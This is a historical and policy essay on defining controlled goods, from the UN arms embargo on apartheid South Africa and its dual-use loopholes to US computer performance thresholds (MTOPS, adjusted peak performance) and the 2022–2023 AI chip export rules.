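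A company could also supply South Africa from a factory outside the United States. Conrad cites an industry analyst's estimate that foreign subsidiaries made more than 70 percent of the computer equipment that American multinationals sold there. In August 1979 an American embassy official in South Africa reported to Washington that most American firms had been "able to continue sales by shifting to non-U.S. sources for components". This was legal as long as the goods contained nothing of American origin, because the rule applied to the goods rather than the company. Andrew Young had warned the Council of roughly this in 1977.

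The rule barred direct sales to Armscor, the state-owned arms company, but Conrad reports that it did not extend to Armscor's subsidiaries, nine of which were publicly known. One subsidiary, Atlas Aircraft, built South Africa's Impala military jets. In autumn 1981 it received a Univac computer from the American company Sperry in a sale that Ronald Reagan's administration approved. The sale required no evasion of the rule because officials did not count Atlas as a "military entity".

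Conrad was a researcher for a Quaker campaign group, and some of his evidence is thin. A South African software catalogue of 1980 listed an IBM "Law Enforcement System", but a catalogue entry does not prove a sale, and IBM eventually said the program was not available there. Equipment bought before 1978 must also be distinguished from new supply. The army's command system ran on IBM machines it already had, and local firms maintained much of the military's computer equipment. IBM and other companies insisted they had stopped selling American equipment directly to the military. If that is right, the ban stopped the most obvious trade, while the security forces kept the equipment they had and bought more through other routes.

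### Could anyone enforce it?

The Heritage Foundation argued in March 1982 that nobody could enforce the controls. It said enforcement would take "an army of U.S. officials" to watch European and Asian exporters, and another group inside South Africa to check its imports. It asked how an embassy official could recognise an American part in a West German light aircraft or American technology inside a Japanese computer, and why South Africa would let foreigners inspect its imports. It also said that South Africa bought only 16.5 percent of its imports from the United States and could get advanced technology elsewhere.

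This is a strong objection to the clause on parts, and the Control Data case supports it. It is much weaker against direct sales, because a company with an order from a police headquarters knows who the customer is without an inspection. The rule was also easier to enforce for computers than for some other goods, because special provisions allowed American officials to visit a machine after the sale and check what it was doing.

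The Commerce Department could cut off a South African buyer who broke a promise, but *United States Restrictions on Exports to South Africa* found little sign that it regularly did so. South Africa's Official Secrets Act restricted what companies there could reveal about security matters, and local law might in some circumstances have made it illegal even to try to apply American end-use conditions. The article proposed requiring exporters to publish certified annual reports on their own compliance and that of their foreign subsidiaries. The Heritage Foundation saw many of the same gaps but wanted to drop the controls on non-military goods.

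The Reagan administration had by then moved partway towards dropping them. On 1 March 1982 the Commerce Department relaxed the rule, saying that it was removing controls that were "detrimental to U.S. business" and had little effect on apartheid. In the summary given by Conrad, who opposed the change, the main revisions were these:

- The army and police could generally buy personal computers, communications equipment, medicine, anti-hijacking gear and goods not under national security controls, provided that the goods did not contribute significantly to military or police functions.
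- Foreign companies could generally sell them systems in which American components made up no more than 20 percent.
- Officials would look favourably on computers for most government agencies and for Armscor's subsidiaries, unless the machines would be used to enforce apartheid.
- They would also look favourably, case by case, on aircraft that could not be put to military or police use.

The 1978 rule restricted exports according to who the customer was. The revised rule also considered how much a product would help that customer. One official told Conrad that the department had no criteria for a significant contribution and would work them out "on an ad-hoc basis". In Kaplow's terms, a rule had become a standard. The revision did reduce over-inclusion, since it is hard to see how refusing medicine to a police hospital weakened apartheid. But it left exporters less certain about the goods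 that mattered most, such as computers and radios.

In *Disapproval of New Trade Policy with South Africa*, a speech to the House of Representatives, Crockett (1982) said that the administration had "effectively dismantled" the ban. He said that the new regulations seriously undermined the spirit of the UN embargo, but did not say outright that they broke it. That caution was reasonable, because Washington had always maintained that its ban on all sales went further than the Council required.

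In September 1985 Reagan tightened the computer controls again. His Executive Order 12532 barred exports of computers and software to South Africa's military, police, prisons and national security agencies, and to agencies that enforced apartheid. It also named Armscor "and its subsidiaries", which closed the gap that had let Atlas buy its Univac. Congress wrote a similar ban into the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986.

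The American controls on exports to the South African military and police ended a few weeks after apartheid did. In 1994 South Africa held its first elections open to all races, and a new government took office on 10 May. The Security Council lifted the embargo on 25 May through Resolution 919. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Exports to South Africa; Removal of Foreign Policy Controls* (1994) repealed the American controls, effective the same day. The US government had a clear reason to end these controls once the military and police served a new government, because the controls were defined by who the customer was.

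### A checklist, or arms only

In 1979 and 1980, the UN committee argued over whether every state should adopt something like the American rule. Minty wanted a more precise definition of "arms and related matériel" and a checklist of the goods it covered. He also wanted a simpler rule banning all supplies to the South African army and police, however a government defined those supplies. He said several states were still selling goods they considered non-military directly to the South African military.

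One member of the UN Security Council's committee proposed that the checklist define "related matériel" as any product or know-how likely to increase South Africa's military or paramilitary capacity. Examples included technology for all kinds of aircraft, telecommunications, all diesel and petrol engines, and some special steels. The committee could compile the list with help from outside experts, such as SIPRI, and send it to all governments.

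Such a list would have put exporters in Oslo and London under the same rules, which neither Norway's copied decree nor Britain's old schedule could do. But the proposed test was so broad that the list would hardly have narrowed the range of controlled goods. An entry for all diesel engines, for example, would have covered those in tractors, fishing boats and hospital generators. The list would have brought certainty mainly by banning a large share of South Africa's industrial imports. Some supporters had no objection to that, and Minty's British Anti-Apartheid Movement wanted to ban all exports to the country.

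Other committee members accepted the need for better monitoring and stricter compliance but said that strengthening the embargo should not mean extending it beyond arms. One pointed out that there was no consensus that the existing embargo was inadequate. Their position had some merit, since the Council had agreed on an arms embargo in 1977 after three members vetoed wider measures, and a total ban on civilian computers would have been a trade sanction imposed by broadening the definition of arms. But limiting the embargo to arms could work only if states agreed on what counted as arms, and they did not agree in the cases of ICL, Safair and Advokaat.

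The committee completed its report on 19 September 1980. In its conclusions, which all members accepted, it found that nobody had adequately defined "arms and related matériel" and that the position of "dual purpose" items was ambiguous. It also noted that some states might be exporting goods to civilian customers who could divert them to military use. It saw "strong circumstantial evidence" that illicit arms transfers were continuing. South Africa's imported military aircraft were still flying, which the committee took as a sign that foreign spares and maintenance were getting through.

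The members did not agree on the remedies. Two of the 16 recommendations dealt directly with the disputed goods. The sixth would have states prohibit exports of dual-purpose items, meaning civilian goods "with the potential for diversion or conversion to military use". In particular, states would stop supplying aircraft, engines and parts, electronic and telecommunications equipment, and computers to any buyer. They would ban exports of four-wheel-drive vehicles only to the military or police. The seventh would define "arms and related matériel" to include all equipment intended for the South African military and police.

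The sixth recommendation would have covered the ICL computers, the L-100s, the Cessnas and Advokaat without any inquiry into the customer. It would also have covered airliners, hospital computers and rural telephone exchanges. The seventh would not have restricted civilian trade, but it would have missed any goods that reached the army through a private buyer. The committee proposed both, so each would have covered some of what the other missed.

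Britain placed a general reservation on all 16 recommendations. France opposed the sixth and had reservations about the seventh. The United States had reservations about the sixth and four others but, unsurprisingly, none about the seventh, since it already banned sales to the South African military and police. If France and Britain had accepted the seventh, the three Western powers could have closed the gap that ICL had used for its police sales. None of the recommendations could become binding without the consent of all three.

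The Council did not debate the report for two years. At the UN Security Council's *2398th Meeting* (1982), on 23 September, Ghana's representative spoke for the African states and renewed the call for a list. He said that "No Government would be in the dark" once the committee had compiled one. He also wanted a total ban on dual-purpose items, arguing that modern warfare relies heavily on electronics that civilians use too. He asked the Council to consider adding oil to the embargo.

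He then said that the legal questions were "a cover for not implementing" the embargo, and that states that wanted it to succeed could make it work under the existing wording. This fits poorly with the demand for a list, because if he was right, a list could not make unwilling states want to enforce the embargo. A list could at least have removed their excuse, since a government that sold a listed computer to the police would have had to break a rule openly instead of interpreting one.

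Meanwhile, the chairman of the Special Committee against Apartheid told the Council that Britain had supplied sophisticated military communications equipment on the ground that it was "dual purpose". By this reasoning, a civilian use was enough to exempt equipment with an undisputed military use. He also cited a newspaper report that South Africa had bought 2,500 electric shock batons from the United States.

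By then, he said, the Council's committee had not met for a long time, and the attitude of the three Western powers had paralysed its monitoring. The committee's next report (UN Security Council, 1989) came more than nine years after its last and covered September 1980 to December 1989.

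## The dual-use list of 1986 and the results of the embargo

Between those two reports the committee did agree on one text, a draft resolution on the embargo's loopholes that its members had spent about 18 months writing and rewriting. The Council adopted it by consensus as Resolution 591 on 28 November 1986. The meeting lasted about half an hour, according to the UN Security Council's *Compte rendu sténographique provisoire de la 2723e séance* (1986), the French record. The committee's chairman, Alleyne of Trinidad and Tobago, said that the embargo had so far been a sort of permeable barrier. Arms and military technology had passed through it freely and built up South Africa's own arms industry.

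### Paragraph 3 and its conditions

In paragraph 3 of Resolution 591, the UN Security Council (1986) urged all states to prohibit exports to South Africa of items that they had reason to believe met these conditions:

- The items were "destined for the military and/or police forces".
- They had "a military capacity".
- They were "intended for military purposes".

Then comes the word "namely", followed by a list: aircraft, aircraft engines, aircraft parts, electronic and telecommunication equipment, computers, and four-wheel drive vehicles.

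The drafters joined the conditions with "and", so an item must meet all of them. The first concerns the buyer, the second the item, and the third its use. A farmer's Land Rover is on the list but fails the first condition. The police computers that Minty had complained about in 1979 are a harder case. Computers are on the list and the police meet the first condition, but keeping files on citizens is not obviously a military purpose. A government could block the sale by arguing that the police were helping to fight an insurgency, or it could take the word "military" literally and allow the sale.

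The second condition is ambiguous in another way. The drafters may have thought that everything on their list had a military capacity, in which case the condition adds nothing. Or perhaps each item had to meet it separately, in which case an office computer might not qualify.

In paragraph 3, "they" refers to states, so the test was whether a government had reason to believe, whereas the American rule of 1978 had depended on what the exporter knew or had reason to know. Paragraph 3 did not require governments to question exporters, and a government that asked no questions would rarely have had such a reason.

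The word "namely" in paragraph 3 closes the list, whereas "including" in Resolution 418 had left it open. An ordinary two-wheel-drive lorry therefore fell outside the request, even if the army had ordered it to carry ammunition. Some entries are very broad, though, and "electronic equipment" could mean a pocket calculator or a radar. Paragraph 3 exempted listed goods that did not meet its conditions about the buyer and the use, while a catch-all clause uses such conditions to cover unlisted goods.

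Resolution 591 was not binding, unlike Resolution 418 of 1977, because the Council used the words "urges", "calls upon" and "requests". It decided only to keep the subject on its agenda. A government that let the South African army buy Land Rovers ignored a request but broke no new obligation. It might still have broken Resolution 418 if a Land Rover for the army counted as a "military vehicle".

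The other paragraphs were also requests. The Council urged states to stop components of embargoed items from reaching the South African forces through third countries. Belgium had told the committee in 1979 that its companies made certain aircraft parts only as subcontractors for manufacturers elsewhere, presumably the kind of trade this paragraph was meant to stop. The Council also called on states to ban spare parts for South Africa's embargoed military equipment and any "official involvement" in maintaining it, a phrase that apparently did not cover private mechanics.

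In paragraph 4, the Council finally tried to define "arms and related matériel". It asked states to include all weapons, ammunition, military and paramilitary police vehicles and equipment, and spare parts and supplies for them. This is hardly more precise than the sentence it was meant to explain, because it still does not settle what makes a vehicle "military". The committee's 1980 proposal to include any equipment intended for the military and police would have settled the question.

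### Two readings of one consensus

Alleyne told the Council that the terms of the draft were clear and needed no further explanation. Sir John Thomson, Britain's representative and the Council's president that month, then said that the text was not mandatory and that Britain had joined the consensus because the text clarified Resolution 418 rather than extending it. He added that neither paragraph 3 nor the definition in paragraph 4 should be read as limiting trade in goods meant for non-military purposes.

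Bulgaria's representative spoke next and interpreted the same text as an obligation to extend the embargo. The Soviet representative had already regretted that the Council could not agree on something stronger. The American representative, Okun, hoped that the resolution would let all nations apply the embargo uniformly. This was optimistic, because two members of the Council interpreted the text in opposite ways within minutes of each other.

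Thomson was right that paragraph 3 was not mandatory. But if paragraph 4 merely clarified a binding resolution, as he argued, everything it mentions had been under a binding embargo since 1977, and a government could not treat the definition as optional.

### A mainframe for an insurance company

Suppose that in 1987 an insurance company in Johannesburg ordered a mainframe (a large central computer that serves a whole organisation) from a European manufacturer.

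The committee's 1980 recommendation would have forbidden the sale, because it covered computers going to any South African buyer. A customs officer would have needed only the invoice to see that the item was a computer bound for South Africa. Paragraph 3 also lists computers, but the official must then check its conditions. If nothing suggests that the insurer will pass the machine to the army or police, the first condition is not met and the sale can go ahead.

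Suppose the insurer rents out its spare computing time and the army is one of its customers. The machine never leaves the insurer's basement, so on an ordinary reading it is not "destined for" the army, although its results are. The 1980 wording would have avoided this problem by barring the sale to any buyer.

| Buyer of the mainframe | 1980 recommendation | Paragraph 3 of Resolution 591 |
|---|---|---|
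| Insurance company | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Insurance company that rents computing time to the army | Forbidden | Probably allowed |
| Police, for files on citizens | Forbidden | Depends on the meaning of "military purposes" |
| State-owned missile factory | Forbidden | Unclear, because an arms company is not part of the armed forces |
| Army, for planning operations | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Officials could have applied Resolution 418's binding ban on equipment for making weapons to the missile factory, if they accepted that a computer counted as such equipment.

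The two texts name almost the same goods. In 1980 the committee attached a condition about the buyer only to four-wheel drive vehicles, but in 1986 the Council attached that condition, and two more, to every item. The change spared insurers, hospitals and universities from a ban and gave exporters who wanted to sell several ways to argue that a sale was innocent.

In October 1985 Commonwealth leaders, including the British prime minister, had used different wording when they agreed to ban sales of computer equipment "capable of being used" by South Africa's military, police or security forces, as *South Africa's Maritime Security Bazaar* recounts. An army can use almost any computer, so read literally, that phrase would also have blocked the insurer's mainframe. Officials would have had to judge only what the machine could be used for, without predicting how a particular buyer would use it.

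### What South Africa could no longer buy

The embargo had its clearest effects on large, obviously military weapons. After the Council adopted Resolution 418, France cancelled delivery of two submarines and two corvettes (small warships) it was building for South Africa. It later sold the submarines to Pakistan and the corvettes to Argentina.

The South African navy never made up the loss during the embargo. According to *Strategic Defence Packages*, a South African investigation report on later arms purchases, the navy entered the 1990s with three submarines more than 20 years old and nine strike craft near the end of their 15-year design life. It could no longer operate effectively in the rough seas around the country or fly helicopters from ships at sea.

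The UN embargo was only partly responsible for this decline. Wessels (2010), a historian of the navy, notes that the Simon's Town Agreement, a naval pact with Britain, had ended in 1975. Money was also short. The navy had approved a requirement for new frigates in 1980, but the project ended in 1991 before construction began, and in 1993 budget limits led the navy to choose smaller corvettes.

The CIA's *South Africa* (1990), a declassified research paper on how the country evaded the embargo, contains an inventory of its forces. Some of the totals follow.

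| Equipment | 1975 | 1985 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 141 | 250 | 250 |
| Helicopters | 75 | 142 | 144 |
| Fighters | 56 | 83 | 77 |
| Bombers | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| C-130 transports | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Destroyers and frigates | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Submarines | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fast attack craft | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The army gained equipment, the air force kept old aircraft flying, and the navy lost its large ships. The fighter total rose because French Mirage F1s arrived under a deal that predated the embargo. By 1989 many of the strike aircraft were 1950s and 1960s designs, and the CIA judged that new combat aircraft were South Africa's most pressing need. All seven C-130s were still in service, which must have required a steady supply of parts.

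The number of weapons is a poor measure of what they could do, and a rebuilt Mirage was different from the aircraft originally made in France. But a country that could import freely would probably not have kept the same bombers for 15 years. South Africa's neighbours were also much weaker, so its forces could fall behind Europe's and still dominate the region.

### Armscor and the arms it built

South Africa had been preparing since the 1960s. By the middle of that decade, nearly 1,000 private companies were involved in arms production, according to Dunne in *The making of arms in South Africa*. The government created Armscor in 1968 to develop and make weapons, and expanded its role in the mid-1970s. At the end of the 1980s, Armscor had more than 20,000 employees and $700 million in assets, and it said that outside contractors did about three-quarters of its work. Employment across the whole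 arms industry peaked at 120,000 in the 1980s, according to Mills and Edmonds in *South Africa's Defence Industry*.

Botha (2003), in *South Africa's Defence Industry*, puts the value of arms production, in constant 1985 prices, at 26 million rand in 1961, 184 million in 1970, 1,705 million in 1980 and 2,056 million in 1989. Output grew about sevenfold in the 1960s, under a voluntary embargo, and about ninefold in the 1970s, when the embargo became binding. In the 1980s it grew by only a fifth. Some of the growth in the 1970s would probably have happened anyway, because South Africa was fighting in Namibia and Angola and had already decided to make more of its own weapons.

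Much of what South Africa's arms industry made came from foreign designs. *Embargo Disimplemented* (Landgren 1989), a SIPRI study, examined the industry sector by sector, from armoured vehicles to military electronics, and traced its dependence on technology from France, West Germany, Israel, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States. It concluded that suppliers had "bent or pre-empted" the embargo rules. South Africa had reached a degree of self-sufficiency by then, though parts of its industry remained vulnerable.

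The CIA's list of major weapons made in South Africa after 1975 supports this. Eleven of its twelve entries for aircraft, engines and missiles include a foreign licence, design or partner. Of the six entries for armoured vehicles, only the one for the Olifant, a modified British tank, does. South Africa could design a good troop carrier by itself, but it still needed help with jet engines and guided missiles.

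South Africa made several of these arrangements before the arms embargo became binding in 1977. It built the Impala jet under an Italian licence from 1964 to 1986, and the French deal for Mirage fighters, worth 480 million dollars with the rest of its package, ran from 1971 to 1977. Its agreement with Israel for patrol boats dated from 1975, and South African yards built such boats under Israeli licence until 1986. Armscor obtained plans for a long-range howitzer from Space Research Corporation in 1976. A later ban on shipments could not take those plans back, and Armscor put the gun into production in 1982.

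A senior Armscor official said in 1987 that South Africa could get any military commodity or technology it needed, but usually at a premium. Armscor had an obvious interest in saying so, but the CIA reached a similar view, predicting in January 1990 that South Africa would go on finding individuals, companies and governments to help it. The agency noted that the embargo also raised costs at home, since the expense of developing a tank would be spread over an order of only about 250.

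In 1986 the Soviet representative told the Council that South Africa spent more than two billion dollars a year on imported military equipment, citing a report by the UN Council for Namibia on member states' contacts with South Africa. That figure seems high, given that the South African government later announced a defence budget of about four billion, although the CIA thought the true budget might be 50 percent larger.

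Armscor tried to recover some of its costs by selling abroad. In 1984 the Council had asked states not to import South African arms, but the request was again not binding. An Armscor spokesman put the country's arms exports for 1987 at about 225 million dollars. Human Rights Watch found that the covert networks that had smuggled military technology into the country were later used to sell its weapons to others.

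The embargo did not stop South Africa from building nuclear weapons either. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told Parliament that the country had built and later dismantled six nuclear bombs. The plant that enriched their uranium predated Resolution 418. In Resolution 591 of 1986, the Council asked states to avoid any nuclear cooperation that "will contribute" to making such weapons, which was broader than the 1977 ban on cooperation in making them. By then South Africa had been producing weapons-grade uranium for years.

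The embargo ended because of domestic politics, not because the UN found that it had worked. According to Human Rights Watch, the 1994 elections and Nelson Mandela's inauguration triggered its removal. The Council ended both the binding ban of 1977 and the requests of 1986 with Resolution 919. Some of South Africa's military plans had been shrinking before then. When Armscor's aircraft company unveiled an attack helicopter in January 1990, an air force chief said that it would be tested but would not go into production, as officials expected budget cuts once regional tensions eased.

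### Poor definition or poor enforcement

A better definition of arms would not have affected South Africa's existing stocks, which by the CIA's estimate gave its forces a 10- to 15-year cushion in 1977. It also would not have ended the old licences, because the fault there was in the wording of Resolution 418, which asked states only to review them, and not in its definitions.

Stopping the smuggling of undisputed weapons was a matter of policing. By 1980, the UN Security Council's committee had collected several cases. The shells from Space Research Corporation travelled through Antigua and Barcelona, and the Dutch authorities found that the cargo manifest did not match the ship's charter agreement. Spain reported that the *Allul*, a ship bound for South Africa, had carried Belgian-made rifles under papers that called them "items" for the Spanish army, which had never ordered them. Britain,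 where the ship had called, replied that the manifest showed no arms, so a list of embargoed goods would not have caught the rifles. Spain concluded that governments were accepting certificates of final destination that had no international standing, and it proposed a standard form for all arms exporters.

Some governments were unwilling to stop helping South Africa. According to the CIA, the country turned mostly to defence industries in Israel and France when a project was beyond its own engineers, particularly in missiles and aircraft. From the early 1980s it developed ballistic missiles, which are "arms" under any reasonable reading of the word, with Israeli cooperation.

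Definition mattered more for the things an arms factory needs. Armscor used advanced computers to design and make weapons, and its plants widely used imported production machinery. Botha adds that the industry still had to import "many ordinary electronic components" even when it could meet most of the army's needs. The disputes over dual-use exports had been about these goods, which suppliers could plausibly call civilian. In the Anti-Apartheid Movement's *How Britain Arms Apartheid*, a memorandum to the British government, the section on "dual purpose" equipment is longer than those on illegal exports, licences, spare parts or British subsidiaries in South Africa.

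Even here, bad drafting is hard to separate from lack of will. The committee had proposed a usable list in 1980, and the Council accepted nearly the same list six years later, once it had conditions attached and was not binding. The final text was left vague partly to win British, French and American consent, so the failure to define dual-use goods resulted from reluctance to control them.

South Africa never faced a list of dual-use goods that was precise, binding and enforced by its main suppliers, so nobody can measure how much such a list would have kept out. The American ban of 1978 comes closest, but the security forces could buy from other countries. A better UN definition would probably have made computers and electronics more expensive and slower to obtain, but cutting off the supply would also have required governments willing to enforce it against their own exporters.

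## Performance thresholds for computers and chips

The UN's 1986 request on South Africa covered "computers" without specifying how powerful they had to be. Western governments came to use speed as the threshold in their controls on the Soviet bloc. They agreed those controls in the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which met in Paris from 1949 to 1994 and included the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study that compares CoCom with today's controls on China, describes the committee as an informal "gentlemen's agreement" whose members negotiated lists of banned technologies. The lists included computers, software, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery.

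A limit on computer speed suited governments that wanted to keep selling ordinary goods to the East. But the Bucy Report, an influential American study of 1976, argued that even commercial computers should be controlled because their widespread use would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. By that reasoning, almost any speed limit would allow the sale of computers that should be controlled.

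CoCom's effect is hard to measure. The Pentagon official in charge of export controls estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. *Hard Then, Harder Now* gives more weight to the Soviet economy's difficulty absorbing the technology it did obtain.

Limits on the fastest computers were at first easy to administer because there were few such machines and American firms made nearly all of them. Japan was the other main producer, and in 1984 it and the United States agreed to coordinate their sales. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a report for the US Congress, describes how the two countries disagreed over the limit in 1993. The United States raised its limit under the agreement to 2,000 units of speed, while Japan protested and raised its own only to 1,500, so a supercomputer rated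 at 1,800 exceeded only Japan's limit.

### How officials calculated speed

Composite theoretical performance was measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). It was theoretical because exporters calculated it from the machine's design instead of timing the machine on a real task.

The formula started with the number of operations a processor could perform each second and adjusted for the length of the numbers it handled. Computers store numbers as strings of binary digits, or bits, and longer strings allow more precision. The American regulations multiplied the rate by 1/3 + w/96, where w was the length of the numbers in bits. A processor doing 1,000 million operations a second on 64-bit numbers scored 1,000 MTOPS, since 1/3 + 64/96 = 1. It scored 500 MTOPS at the same rate on 16-bit numbers. Further rules combined the scores of individual processors in machines that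 had several.

This adjustment caused trouble once manufacturers added sound and video circuits to cheap processors. Suppose such a circuit does four 16-bit operations in the time the processor needs for one 64-bit operation. Its score is 4 × 0.5 = 2, compared with 1 for the 64-bit operation, so the official rating doubles although the machine is no better at simulating a warhead. The Bureau of Industry and Security conceded in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) that the measure could overstate scientific computing ability by up to a factor of two.

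### A limit that rose a thousandfold

The American limits below come from McLoughlin and Fergusson and from reports by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. The limits from 1996 onward apply to "tier 3" countries, a group of about 50 that included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. The dates from 1999 to 2002 are when the limits were announced.

| Date | Licence needed above |
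|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| July 1999 | 6,500 MTOPS for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian buyers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure |

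The limit rose nearly a thousandfold in a decade because ordinary machines kept reaching it. In 2004 most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1992 limit, so officials would have had to license home computers if they had kept that limit. American engineers had designed the F-22, the country's most advanced fighter, on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS.

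The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) allowed "Tier 2" countries, which included South Africa under its new government and much of Latin America, to buy machines of up to 45,000 MTOPS without a licence. Three months later the US government abolished that tier and grouped its members with Western Europe and Japan, according to the Bureau's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001).

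Officials tried to set each limit slightly ahead of the market. In 1996 they exempted computers that were widely available or would be within two years, as the Department of Commerce's *Foreign Policy Export Controls* explains. By August 2000 they were looking only about six months ahead. Industry expected an eight-processor machine rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001, so officials set the limit at 28,000.

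The forecasts were sometimes wrong. In December 2001 the president's report to Congress predicted that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, rated near 190,000 MTOPS, would be common in early 2002, and named ten companies as their makers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) checked with all ten and found that only one, Unisys, was producing such a server. Commerce officials had not formally studied foreign supply because, they said, industry had made its case informally.

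### The same limit for different buyers

From 1996 to 2000, military buyers in tier 3 faced a lower limit than civilian ones. A 5,000-MTOPS computer could be exported to a Chinese bank without a licence, but exporting it to a Chinese army laboratory required one. The rule combined a performance threshold with an end-user control like the one the United States had used for computer sales to South Africa.

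The split was not always observed. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that Russia reportedly evaded the licensing rules to get 16 IBM computers for Arzamas-16, where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. After two years of negotiation, Russia agreed to move the computers to a new commercial centre in the same town. A Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer without a licence to a weapons research institute of the Chinese army, and the computer went back to the United States in 1997.

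Congress responded by requiring inspections after delivery, so the performance threshold determined how many machines officials had to visit. In January 2002 a Commerce official testified that about 700 inspections were overdue. Some were for computers so outdated that they no longer needed a licence.

### Small machines joined into large ones

The limit applied to each machine separately, so a buyer who couldn't import a fast computer could import several slower ones and connect them into a cluster. Each machine then worked on part of a problem.

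GAO concluded in 2000 that US export controls on high-performance computers were ineffective (*System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective*). A Commerce Department advisory committee had reported in May 1999 that people were building computer clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. The president set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS the following year. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, wrote that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". One Indian centre was advertising its own cluster design while it was on the US list of foreign buyers linked to weapons programmes.

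GAO also found that MTOPS was a poor measure of a single machine's computing power. The score depended heavily on the processor's clock rate and left out how fast the machine fetched data from memory and how its parts communicated. Government, industry and academic experts at a 1997 meeting had found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

The number also had little connection to any particular danger. A study sponsored by the Defense and Commerce Departments had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Of these, 47 fell between 20,000 and 28,000, the range that officials were about to exempt from licensing. The president's August 2000 report mentioned only 22 applications and did not assess how any of them would affect national security.

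"Ineffective" was probably too strong a word for some kinds of work. Staff at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was easier to build than to run, because without the manufacturer's software people had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand. The State Department argued in 2002 that clustering had made high-performance computers impossible to control effectively, but a Defense Department analysis of October 2001 had concluded that a cluster did not match a single powerful machine. GAO complained in 2002 that the higher limit would let countries buy computers they had struggled to build, which suggests that the old limit had still been restricting them.

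### Why keep a flawed number?

Critics wanted to abolish MTOPS. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, said that no single figure could measure a system's performance and that the dual-use controls on such computers should also end. In January 2001 President Clinton supported ending the controls, but a 1997 law required him to keep a limit.

According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, supporters answered that an imperfect benchmark was better than none. It applied to every type of computer, gave exporters and officials a common classification, and could rise as the technology improved. A manufacturer could calculate the score before taking an order, and two manufacturers with the same design would get the same result.

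The limit also came to exempt most trade, partly because officials kept raising it. American companies exported $780 million of computers and components to China in 2004, while licence applications for computer equipment, technology and software going there covered about $35 million that fiscal year. But a limit that is raised whenever the market reaches it can only delay buyers, and how much the delay matters depends on whether they need the newest machine.

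### The formula of 2006

In 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, a measure that the 40 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed on the previous December. Exporters now counted only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more, the kind used in scientific simulation. They multiplied each processor's peak rate by a weight and added the results to get a total in weighted teraflops. One teraflop is a trillion such calculations a second.

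The weight was 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once, and 0.3 for others. With the limit set at 0.75, a vector supercomputer needed a licence above 0.83 teraflops (0.75 ÷ 0.9), while a cluster of ordinary processors could reach 2.5 teraflops (0.75 ÷ 0.3) without one. Officials had concluded that they could still control specially built vector machines but not commodity clusters, and they cited Chinese clusters among the world's 500 fastest computers as a reason for setting the limit at 0.75.

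The new formula was easier to calculate, although the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) is 32 pages long. Exporters often don't need to do the calculation themselves, because Intel publishes the values for its processors.

In *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), GAO could not work out why officials had set the threshold at 0.75, because they had not recorded their steps. Since 2002, Commerce had licensed 29 computers for tier 3 countries under extensive conditions, and all but one could now be exported without a licence. The Defense Department replied that it was impractical to analyse every military use and that such computers last only three to six years. GAO answered that a computer too old for the US government could still be useful to another country's weapons designers.

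A later rule, reproduced in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, raised the limit after a report to Congress in February 2011. According to Nvidia's specifications, a single A100 chip, which went on sale in 2020, performs 9.7 trillion 64-bit calculations a second. Even at the lower weight, that is 2.9 weighted teraflops, nearly four times the 2006 limit for a whole supercomputer.

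### From supercomputers to AI chips

In October 2022 the US government applied the same method to the chips used to train and run AI models. It required a licence to send a chip to China if the chip reached two thresholds, one for arithmetic speed and one for how fast it exchanged data with other chips. The second threshold, 600 gigabytes a second, was aimed at clusters, because thousands of chips can train a large model together only if they exchange data quickly.

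The arithmetic figure is now called total processing performance (TPP). Exporters calculate it by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the bit length of the numbers. Halving the bit length often doubles a chip's speed, and the multiplication cancels this out. The A100, for example, does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers or 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both give a TPP of 4,992.

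In 2006, officials removed calculations on short, low-precision numbers from the computer performance formula because they considered them a nuisance. The formula was designed around physics simulations. AI training tolerates low precision, so by 2022 the government most needed to count the calculations that the formula left out.

The 2022 rule required a licence for chips that reached both a TPP of 4,800 and a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 was just above the first limit and exactly at the second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same arithmetic performance but a data rate of 400 gigabytes a second, so it could be exported without a licence.

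A year later the government dropped the data-rate limit and introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. Density makes it harder to escape by selling a big chip in pieces. Cut an A100 into three equal chips and each scores only 1,664, but the density is unchanged, so each still needs a licence. Cut it into four and each scores 1,248, which is below every limit. For chips meant for data centres, the main category from November 2023 covered those with either of the following:

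- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92

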